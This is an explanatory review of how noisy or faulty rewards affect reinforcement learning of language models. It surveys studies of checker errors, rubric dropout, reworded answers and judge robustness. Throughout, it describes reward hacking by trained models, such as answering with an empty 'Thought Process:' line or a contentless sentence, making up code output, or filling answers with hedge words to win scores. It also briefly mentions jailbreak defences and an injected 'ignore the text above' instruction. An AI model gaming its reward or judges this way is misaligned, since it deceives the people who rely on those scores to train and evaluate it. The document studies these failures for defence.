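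Plesner and colleagues also tried other rates of whole-group flips. Averaged over two late checks, Qwen3 8B's score stayed within one point of its clean score at rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean score to 1.8 points above it, so the uncertainty is larger than the measured effect.

Human raters can make both kinds of error. A rater's generous mood cancels out if it raises the scores of all the answers to a question equally, as when one rater compares two answers. A lapse of concentration while reading one answer affects only that answer's score, so it doesn't cancel out. Using a different rater for each answer makes lasting differences in generosity between raters into this second, more harmful kind of error.

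Real checkers seem to fall between the two. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different answers to the same question. Some of that correlation may come from the question's difficulty. The errors also depended on the form of the answer, which makes them partly systematic.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

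Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in the reward on one task. Their models worked out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers had the exact results, so they could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. They trained each model for 500 steps, with four answers per question, and then tested it on 500 new sums.

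| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, % right | OLMo3-7B, % right |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the true result | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

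Random errors mainly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short at the end of the run in which the checker rejected half of its right answers. The "Certainly" trigger caused a plateau. Both models learned to begin with the word, which earned full reward every time, so they mostly did the sum properly but had no incentive to become more accurate. The "python" trigger caused a collapse because the models wrote Python code they couldn't run and made up the output, instead of simply inserting the word. The pattern was the same in three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

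Right answers still earned full reward in both trigger experiments, which was the highest score available with either the faulty checker or the perfect one. A wrong answer containing "python" only tied with a right one. The collapse therefore can't have happened because a model found a response with higher expected approval than an honest one. The learning process determined which of the tied responses became common.

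Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse such ties mathematically. They follow the average update, with no sampling noise, and ask when exploits gain on right answers although both earn the same reward. Let $q$ be the share of exploits among accepted responses. In the simplest case the model adjusts three separate probabilities, for right answers, exploits and rejected answers, and their condition for $q$ to grow reduces to

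$$2q - 1 > 0.$$

Whichever is more common at the start, exploits or right answers, increases its lead, because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often. If a model starts with 20% exploits and 10% right answers, exploits come to dominate, and if the two figures are swapped, right answers do. In a real network the same parameters produce both kinds of response, so learning to answer correctly can also make exploits more or less likely. The formula for that case has a second term, which can outweigh the initial lead. Zero-mean noise doesn't alter the average change in the model here, but a few lucky scores early in a run could make the less common kind of response overtake the other, and it would then have the advantage.

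Egashira and colleagues found that starting frequency mattered in practice. They chose about sixty three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers and trained a separate model with each as the trigger. "Reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of the original answers and tended to appear in wrong ones. The model trained with it as the trigger repeated the prompt over and over and got 2% of sums right. "Let me verify" was about as closely linked to wrong answers but occurred in only 5.9% of answers. The model trained with that trigger never adopted the phrase and got 89% of sums right. In another test, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the fault in the checker did not harm it.

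An exploit can also fail when the judge is perfectly consistent, because the model can't produce the trigger reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain interval, most runs were merely delayed, and false acceptances stayed below 30%. Wider intervals were easier to exploit, as were intervals around 300, close to the length the model would have settled on anyway.

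The claim that models don't exploit a trigger that works only half the time comes from an appendix to the same paper. When "python" was accepted 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen run headed toward collapse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger, and the learning curve was close to the clean one.

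Making the trigger unreliable also reduced its average reward, so this result doesn't show that unreliability alone makes exploits fail. At 50%, a wrong answer with the word "python" earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer earned 1. A test of noise alone would have given a reward of 2 half the time, keeping the average at 1, but Egashira and colleagues did not run that version. The appendix gives no reason for the result. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to the trigger's low "conditional advantage", which measures how much more often answers containing the trigger are right than answers in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because the measure uses true correctness and so doesn't depend on how often the checker wrongly rewards the trigger.

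The lower average doesn't fully explain the result either. Early in training the models got only about a fifth of sums right, so a trigger worth 0.5 should still have earned more reward than honest answers. Perhaps honest accuracy rose too fast for the trigger to keep that advantage. Making Qwen's choice of words less random, without any training, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, enough to match the trigger.

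### Dropping grading criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing noise that doesn't change the average score. Its models answered open-ended medical and scientific questions, and a language model graded each answer against a list of around 30 criteria per question, such as whether the answer named the right age range or was well organized. Many criteria recur across questions, so a model can satisfy "well organized" every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

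At each step, the researchers removed a random part of the list from the reward. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same shortened list, because with separate lists the comparison would partly reflect which answer got the easier one. Shared errors did less harm in Plesner and colleagues' experiments for much the same reason.

To see what this does to the average, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the difference between answer $i$'s result on that criterion and the group's average result. The answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is $u_i = \sum_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the lead has

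$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

Every lead shrinks by the same factor on average, so the order of the answers doesn't change, but the variance depends on the answer. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. At $f = 0.5$ both have an average lead of 3. The first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.2. An exploit that satisfies one criterion with little effort resembles the first answer, and an answer that is better all round resembles the second.

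Larger noise slows learning only if the algorithm gives noisier signals less weight, because random errors cancel in a plain average of updates. Many optimizers, including the widely used Adam, do this by dividing each step by the typical size of recent steps. By a rough calculation, that would give the first answer 71% of a noiseless step and the second 93%. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that noisy gradients slow progress in their direction. They call this a "motivating intuition" and say they have not established it as the mechanism.

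They graded the models every 20 steps on separate sets of questions, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for their largest model (8 billion parameters). The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
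| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria barely changed the best scores in medicine and raised them slightly in science, but it made a larger difference later in training. Without dropout, the training judge's scores kept rising while the stronger judge's fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so most of the decline remained. The gap persisted when the researchers extended the runs to two full passes through the data, which is evidence against dropout merely delaying the same collapse.

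Dropping about 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a late score of 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout. The variance formula alone doesn't predict this, since the noise is as large at 60% as at 40%, and larger relative to the average lead. Yang and colleagues think the shortened lists no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. A 40% run gained only 0.4 points, less than the runs at 30% and 50%, so either the benefit doesn't follow the noise closely or the runs vary a lot by chance.

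Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so an exploit that satisfies them still gets some reward at seven steps out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. Late scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose by another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine. Human raters would have the same problem, because a rater who overlooks one sign of a confident tone will probably notice another.

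Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is a smaller model in medicine, which the researchers trained twice with 50% dropout. Its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The two runs differed by 3.1 points, more than the larger model's gain of about two points in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but a variance effect is only one possible explanation for it. Dropping criteria also kept the model's answers more varied late in training, and that variety may have protected the model in some other way.

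### Small noise on exact rewards

The most direct way to test noise with an unchanged average is to add random numbers to the rewards. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added them to rewards from fixed rules, which score an answer on points such as correctness and format. The noise usually had a standard deviation of about 0.03, on a scale where a right answer earns 1. After training with it, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 89.1% after ordinary GRPO. On the harder MATH set, it solved 52.6%, compared with 48.0%. The noisy runs reached the ordinary runs' final accuracy in about a ninth of the steps, and models from the Llama and Mistral families also improved.

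GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain how such small numbers can matter. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero. Suppose noise turns four rewards of 1 into 1.02, 0.97, 1.01 and 1.00. Dividing their differences from the mean by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of 1.07, −1.60, 0.53 and 0. The update is now full-sized and entirely random. Wei and colleagues believe that such updates help the model explore when it would otherwise be stuck. They also prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the proof covers the plain gradient, before GRPO's division.

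So the random pushes that may have harmed Plesner and colleagues' models seem to have helped here. The size of the noise may explain the difference. When the true rewards in a group differ, noise of 0.03 hardly affects the comparison, whereas a flip reverses it. Wei and colleagues also found that noise about ten times larger could hurt performance. When they replaced the rules with a reward model that gives continuous scores, the same small noise had no visible effect, presumably because the scores in a group were never exactly equal. This setup is more relevant to models trained on human approval. The experiment also provides little evidence about exploits, since the rules were meant to be accurate.

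Rewards can change what a model does even when they carry no information. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, purely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Every answer had the same expected reward, so the average reward did not favor any of them. One proposed explanation is that clipping amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of code. Another is that the model had seen the test problems before. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

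### Keeping the best score and giving up after a bad one

Noise that leaves the average score unchanged can also favour one kind of answer because of how a learner collects scores. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but their scores have a spread of 1 for the first kind and 3 for the second. A developer gets one score for each of fifty answers of each kind and keeps the answer with the highest score. The best score will be about 2.2 points above average for the first kind and about 6.7 for the second, so the winner almost always comes from the noisier kind. That kind could be 4.5 points worse on average and still produce equally high best scores. The chosen answer tends to be worse than its score suggests, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, a name that James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. Averaging a hundred scores for each answer cuts both spreads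 tenfold, and a disadvantage of 0.45 points is then enough to cancel the noisier kind's advantage.

Learners that stop trying what once failed have the opposite bias. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. Suppose an option wins a point 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time, while the alternative always scores zero. The risky option is better by 0.2 points per try on average, but a learner that gives it up as soon as its running total falls below zero will eventually do so with probability $0.4/0.6$, or two times in three. After early losses, the learner stops collecting the evidence that would correct its low estimate, whereas after early wins it keeps trying the option and its estimate becomes more accurate.

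One of the two biases favors narrow exploits, and the other favors broad ones. Suppose a private joke earns 10 extra points from one rater in ten and nothing from the rest, while a confident tone earns 1 extra point from everyone. Each is worth 1 point on average. If a developer collects one score for each of fifty answers of each kind and keeps the highest-scoring answer, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one joke reaches a rater who rewards it, in which case a joke wins. A learner that drops any trick the first time it earns no extra points will drop the joke after one try nine times in ten, but will keep the tone.

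Reinforcement learning lies between these extremes, since it uses bad scores as well as good ones and makes unlucky answers rarer without ruling them out. GRPO favors the steady trick because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose one answer in a group of eight uses a trick, and the other seven earn the same lower score. When the trick works, its advantage is 2.65 whether it adds 1 point or 10, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the points added. The confident tone gets that advantage every time, while the joke gets it one time in ten, for an average of 0.26.

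Ordinary variation among the other answers narrows the gap. If their scores have a spread of 3, the tone's average advantage is about 0.31 and the joke's is about 0.20. Dr. GRPO, a variant that El Mansouri and colleagues also analyse, leaves out the division, so the two tricks gain equally on average. With the same raters and average scores, a developer's choice of update rule can therefore determine whether noise favours the broad exploit.

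## Whether exploits found against machine judges are narrow or broad

Perception noise removes an exploit only if small changes break the exploit, so the noise's value as a filter depends on how fragile real exploits are. This is hard to test on people, because a rater who has just read one version of an answer can't judge a second version independently. A machine judge can score each version independently, so researchers can reword an answer that fooled it and score the new version, or give the same answer to another judge. These tests have found both narrow and broad exploits, sometimes in the same trained model.

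### Rewording a trained model's answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with one of these judges, Skywork, as the only source of reward. Skywork's score for the last step estimates the chance that the solution succeeds. During training, this score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%.

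The researchers then gave the trained model problems from the 2025 competition and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's 0.641, and the reworded versions 0.472. Training had therefore raised the average score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%.

Rewording imitates a reader who takes in the meaning of a passage but not its exact words. By this test, nearly half of the gain was narrow, meaning that it depended on exact wording. Rewording affects ordinary solutions much less. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions for a larger Skywork judge, scores fell by only 0.02 on average. The two figures come from judges of different sizes, but the contrast suggests that training had found phrasings that the judge scored especially highly.

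The other 57% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, survived rewording. Very little of it can have come from correct reasoning that led to a right answer, because the reworded solutions still earned a predicted success rate of 47%, while the model being trained had almost never solved its training problems. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate and flawed, so most of the surviving gain probably came from a broad exploit, in which complicated-looking working raises the judge's score however it is worded. Some of the gain may instead reflect sensible steps toward answers that the model never reached.

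The rewording itself may account for another part. GPT-4o, which writes far better than the trained model, produced the reworded versions, and a judge that favors fluent text may have scored them higher. Tiwari and colleagues didn't reword the untrained model's solutions for comparison. If rewording would have raised those scores from 0.246 to 0.30, only 0.17 points of the surviving gain would be due to training. If the rewording was awkward and lowered scores, more than 57% of the gain would be broad.

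A second judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, checks for the first wrong step and gives a solution the score of its worst step. The model trained against it soon answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero. The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so the judge had nothing to mark wrong. Other sentences without a mathematical claim would presumably have worked too, which would make the exploit broad across wordings as well as problems. It may still be narrow across judges, since one that estimates the chance of success is unlikely to reward a solution that never starts.

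### How rewording moves ordinary scores

Narrow exploits can exist only if a judge's scores change sharply between similar texts. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by taking pairs of answers, one known to be better, and altering the prompts or answers in 28 ways that should leave the order unchanged. The alterations included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around it, and translating it into Spanish and back. All ten judges became less accurate, in many cases worse than guessing. The most accurate of the seven judges that output a numerical score lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

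Wu and colleagues also trained a judge to be steadier. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ they generated a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and they added a penalty to the judge's training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The penalty makes the judge's scores vary less across paraphrases, much as smoothing would. The table shows how many points of accuracy a standard judge and one with the penalty each lost when the researchers altered the texts.

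| Type of question | Standard: paraphrase | Standard: other alterations | Steadier: paraphrase | Steadier: other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Paraphrasing did less damage than the other alterations, except on safety questions. Training on paraphrases still helped against alterations the judge had never seen, such as an instruction to ignore the text above. Flattening reduced accuracy here too, though only slightly. On unaltered chat pairs, for example, the steadier judge was 90.5% accurate instead of 93.6%.

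A search can find broad exploits even where small changes to the text sharply change the score. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, every good answer put its result in a box and every bad one put it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. This weakness is broad because a model could box its results on every problem, and paraphrasing its reasoning wouldn't remove the advantage.

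The steadier judge led to better answers. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the judge scored highest. Another language model preferred the steadier judge's choices to the standard judge's in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the figure was between 52% and 58%. This suggests that some of what a search gains from a standard judge depends on exact wording. The evidence is modest because picking the best of 64 is a mild search and the same Llama model wrote the paraphrases and compared the answers.

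### Empty phrases that fool many judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the clearest evidence of broad exploits. Its researchers asked language models to decide whether responses to reasoning questions were correct, and submitted responses that contained no answer at all. There were ten of these, including "Thought process:", "Solution" and single punctuation marks, and the questions came from five test sets. A sound judge would reject every one. Gupta and Joshi report these average rates of wrongful acceptance:

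| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

In the worst case, a judge accepted 95.1% of the responses. Even GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of responses that were only a punctuation mark. The newest of these judges dates from 2024. Judges that the researchers trained accepted almost none of the responses, so the weakness is not inevitable.

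The exploit is broad across questions, because the same phrase works on hundreds of them. It is also fairly broad across wordings, since several quite different openings have the same effect. A judge that misread a few characters of "Thought process:" would probably still accept it. The exploit is less broad across judges, because the highest acceptance rate among them is thirteen times the lowest.

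A model in training can find such an exploit by itself. When the researchers trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, in which the judge answered only yes or no. Five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and this pattern was established within about 170 steps. The other five runs did not collapse, so whether a model learns even a trick as simple as writing nothing depends partly on chance in the early steps.

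Li and colleagues also looked for short additions that would make a judge approve wrong answers. Realistic additions worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models, and at most 23% of the time on those built from Qwen or Gemma. Huang and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also summarize, found that simple patterns fooled up to 77.9% of the time judges that write out a verdict, while judges that only classify an answer stayed robust.

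Reward models show the same mixture of common and individual weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight of them on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the judge. The models chose the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but every model did poorly on at least one type of exploit. When the altered answer had its cautious qualifications removed to make it sound more confident, one model chose the good answer only 21% of the time and another 40%. A panel of judges could catch exploits that fool only some of its members, but less often than you would expect from its size, because judges share many errors.

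### Optimized strings and ordinary language

The breadth of an exploit may depend on how someone searched for it. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to choose 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) that raised their judges' scores for eight flawed solutions, then inserted the same tokens into eight other flawed solutions. On the small Skywork judge, the average score of the new solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924. On the larger Skywork judge it rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and on the Qwen judge it fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

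The strings that worked on the small judge were mostly connecting and formatting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues perturbed these strings and found that the surrounding region where scores stayed high was 2.2 times as large as the region around random strings. So an exploit can be broad even when a program has optimized every token of it. The region was larger still on the Qwen judge, yet the string failed on new problems, so an exploit that survives small changes may still fail on a different question.

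The Qwen judge resisted this attack but gave a perfect score to the empty sentence that a model found during ordinary training. This is probably because the judge scores a response by its worst step. The attack could add tokens but couldn't remove the flawed step, while a model in training can leave out every step that might be wrong. Testing a judge with optimized strings can therefore miss its broadest weakness.

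In a parallel case from chatbot safety, Alexander Robey and colleagues published SmoothLLM in 2023, a defence against prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes the majority result. This stopped brittle strings of optimized characters far better than it stopped attacks in ordinary language, such as an invented story that justifies the request, because a persuasive story still makes sense with a few typing errors in it. Later evaluations generally found the same weakness.

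Reinforcement learning resembles the attacks written in ordinary language, since it can reinforce only what the model happens to write. If a run samples 64,000 answers, a trick that already appears in one answer in a thousand will turn up about 64 times. A trick that requires one exact sequence of ten tokens, each with a 10% chance of appearing, has a one-in-ten-billion chance per answer and will almost certainly never appear. Training therefore tends to find broad exploits first, even against a judge without noise. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that models mostly adopted triggers they already used often.

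Once a broad habit is common, the model produces many versions of it, so training can refine the wording in small steps. That would explain why the model trained against Skywork had a broad gain from elaborate working, which persisted after rewording, and a further gain from particular phrasings.

### Flat optima and accurate judges

If many exploits are narrow, a developer might steer training away from them without adding noise to the judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to do this by favouring flat optima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly lower its score.

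They argue that flatness is linked to the judge's accuracy. If small changes to the parameters hardly lower the score, small changes to the answers should hardly lower it either, so few pairs of similar answers will receive very different scores. They also assume that true quality changes gradually, so a large difference in score between two similar answers must be an error by the judge.

Suppose true quality differs by at most $L\delta$ between answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other. Let $P$ be the chance that two of the model's answers are that close and yet differ in score by more than $K$, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the judge's loss, the usual measure of how badly a reward model predicts preferences, exceeds that of a perfect judge by at least

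$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in score into a probability of winning a comparison. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Sharp peaks in a judge's scores imply that it is inaccurate, but a judge without them can also be inaccurate, because the result sets only a minimum for the error. For example, a judge may give three extra points to every flattering answer, and fewer as the flattery gradually fades, without producing any sharp differences. The formula then gives a minimum error of zero, although the judge is badly wrong.

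To favour flat optima, Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty for steepness from the usual objective. If $J(\phi)$ is the average score of a model with parameters $\phi$, training maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the penalty's effect exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it. They calculate the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, calculate the gradient again and use the difference between the two. In one setup this lengthened each parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

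They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. The judge was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answers.

| Training against the language-model judge | 0.5B model, % right | 1.5B model, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Drift penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Steepness penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |

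Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as they began doing so. The steepness penalty prevented the collapse and beat the drift penalty for both models. It also helped with open-ended instructions, where a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% under a drift penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts in that test, so answers that matched its biases would have been scored as better. In a separate summarization experiment, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error fell together during training.

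These results don't show that the prevented exploits were narrow, because flatness in a model's parameters is different from breadth across wordings. The proof assumes that a model's answers vary by a fixed amount around an average, but a language model can put almost all its probability on one answer. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ that a model uses an exploit worth $h$ points. The average gain is $hp$, and its slope is $hp(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the slope is $0.25h$, but at $p = 0.99$ it is only about $0.01h$. Once the model uses the exploit almost every time, the average gain is nearly flat in $\theta$, whether the exploit is a general tone or a string that fails if one comma moves.

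Every score comes from one judge, so the calculation doesn't account for how many raters an exploit works on. An exploit that works only on this judge can be as flat as one that works on every rater.

A broad exploit can therefore be flat, and it will often be flatter than a narrow one. Suppose a small change to the parameters lowers the model's chance of writing each token of a 20-token string correctly to 95%. The model then writes the exact string only 36% of the time, but most of its phrasings still have a confident tone. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect optima and could even cause reward hacking. They didn't observe this and know of no judges that have such optima. The two judges in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments are possible candidates. One has wide regions around its optimized strings, and the other gave a perfect score to an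 empty sentence. Nobody has measured how flat those exploits are in the parameters of a trained model.

The penalty may have worked because it makes any valuable new habit harder to learn. With a single parameter, the model maximizes $hp - \gamma h^2p^2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is how often it uses the exploit, $h$ is how many points the exploit is worth and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\gamma h$ exceeds about 5.2, the total falls over a range of $p$ around 0.21, which a model that rarely uses the exploit has to cross before it uses it often. This obstacle grows with $h$ but doesn't depend on the exploit's breadth, and it would hinder an equally valuable honest habit just as much.

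### Treating close scores as ties

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a different fault in judges. Many questions have several equally good answers, but a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Training then pushes the model being trained toward whichever answer scores slightly higher, though the difference may have nothing to do with quality. They propose treating close scores as ties.

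Their method, like Rubric Dropout, makes random omissions in the judging. It switches off 2% of the reward model's units at random and scores the answer again, four times in all, to estimate how uncertain each score is. If two scores differ by $d$ and have estimated spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that the true difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}.$$

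The method groups answers so that this probability is above a set level, such as 80%, for every pair within a group. Every answer in a group then receives the group's rank as its reward.

One example from Viswanathan and colleagues is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A reward model called Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, both of whom won a title. The tolerance for this model is 10. If each score had a spread of 2, the formula would give a probability of 86% and the two answers would tie. With spreads of 5, it would give 66% and they would not tie. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a tie less likely. Two scores more than 10 points apart can never tie, because the probability is then below one half. Whether two answers tie depends mostly on the difference between their scores, and the random dropout only makes the rule stricter.

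The method therefore removes exploits that gain few points, whether they are narrow or broad. In the smoothing example, the honest answer scored 6, the broad exploit 7 and the narrow exploit 10. If scores within 2 points of each other count as ties, the broad exploit loses its advantage over the honest answer, but the narrow exploit still wins. Perception noise of size 1 instead eliminated the narrow exploit and left the broad one in first place.

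Treating close scores as ties worked against a broad exploit in an experiment with cautious language. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that mostly rewarded following instructions, but 10% or 20% of them rewarded words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With the 20% mixture, a model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with these words and eventually got worse at following instructions. Asked a riddle, it answered that it was "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". Using ties kept the hedging in check and preserved performance on the main task. Hedging is a broad exploit because it works with many different words and on almost any question, but ties could remove it because each instance added little to the score.

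Their theory depends on such exploits staying small, because it assumes that a judge's irrelevant preferences never shift a score by more than half the gap between adjacent quality levels. The Wimbledon scores violate that assumption. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, while Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, got −18.8. Since the wrong answer scored higher, no grouping of these scores can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

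Viswanathan and colleagues also tried averaging the four scores that each answer received with different units switched off. This is a kind of smoothing over the judge's internal state, and it didn't help. Their measure averages how well a judge tells good answers from bad ones and how well it treats equally good answers alike. One reward model scored 69.2 with raw scores, 63.3 with averaged scores and 80.6 with grouped scores. For the other three, averaging made almost no difference. The test used a fixed set of answers that nobody had optimized against the judge, so it doesn't rule out a benefit during training.

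Grouping did help in training Llama-3.1-8B with four reward models. It beat training on raw scores by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons and was never significantly worse. It slowed training by about 15%.

Small exploits can still add up. Four tricks worth 3 points each would together gain 12, which is more than the tolerance of 10. But a model that finds only one trick will usually get no reward for it, so it would have to find several at once by chance.

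## Whether human noise smooths, and which exploits survive it

Only perception noise can filter out narrow exploits, so protection against them depends on how much of human noise is perception noise. People presumably misread some responses and mismark others, but most experiments on rater consistency measure how often a person's mark changes without recording why.

### What a repeated judgment reveals

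The simplest way to measure a rater's noise is to show her the same response twice. If she gives two different marks, she may have slipped in marking, or she may have noticed different things each time. A little calculus suggests a better test. Suppose again that a number $x$ describes the response, and that the rater misjudges it by a small random error $d$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Her mark is roughly

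$$s(x+d) \approx s(x) + s'(x)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}s''(x)\,d^2,$$

so her average mark is $s(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 s''(x)$. At the top of a peak the curvature $s''$ is negative, and her average falls below an attentive rater's mark. At the bottom of a dip it is positive, and her average rises above it. Score noise leaves the average alone in both places. Comparing hurried marks with careful ones can therefore separate the two kinds of noise, but comparing hurried marks with each other can't.

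Most experiments make the second comparison. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then judged some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same mark in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. When the two answers were identical, they gave the top mark 46 times out of 48. These results fit either kind of noise. Slips in marking should affect identical pairs too, but an upward slip can't show at the top of the scale, and the slip rate that would explain the changed marks predicts only three or four lower marks among the 48, where there were two.

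Close decisions are the least stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. When they had first marked one response as only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" response. We would expect this from either kind of noise, because a small error can reverse a close decision.

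People can also lose track of what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and they didn't notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that raters hold many preferences weakly, though it doesn't show that they would choose differently on a second reading.

### Tiredness, changing standards and taste

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a common symptom of fatigue, in which a rater repeats one label without thinking. Three raters labelled batches of text, and their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches. The trend was clear in two of the three. Agreement among all three fell most steeply in the batches with the most long runs.

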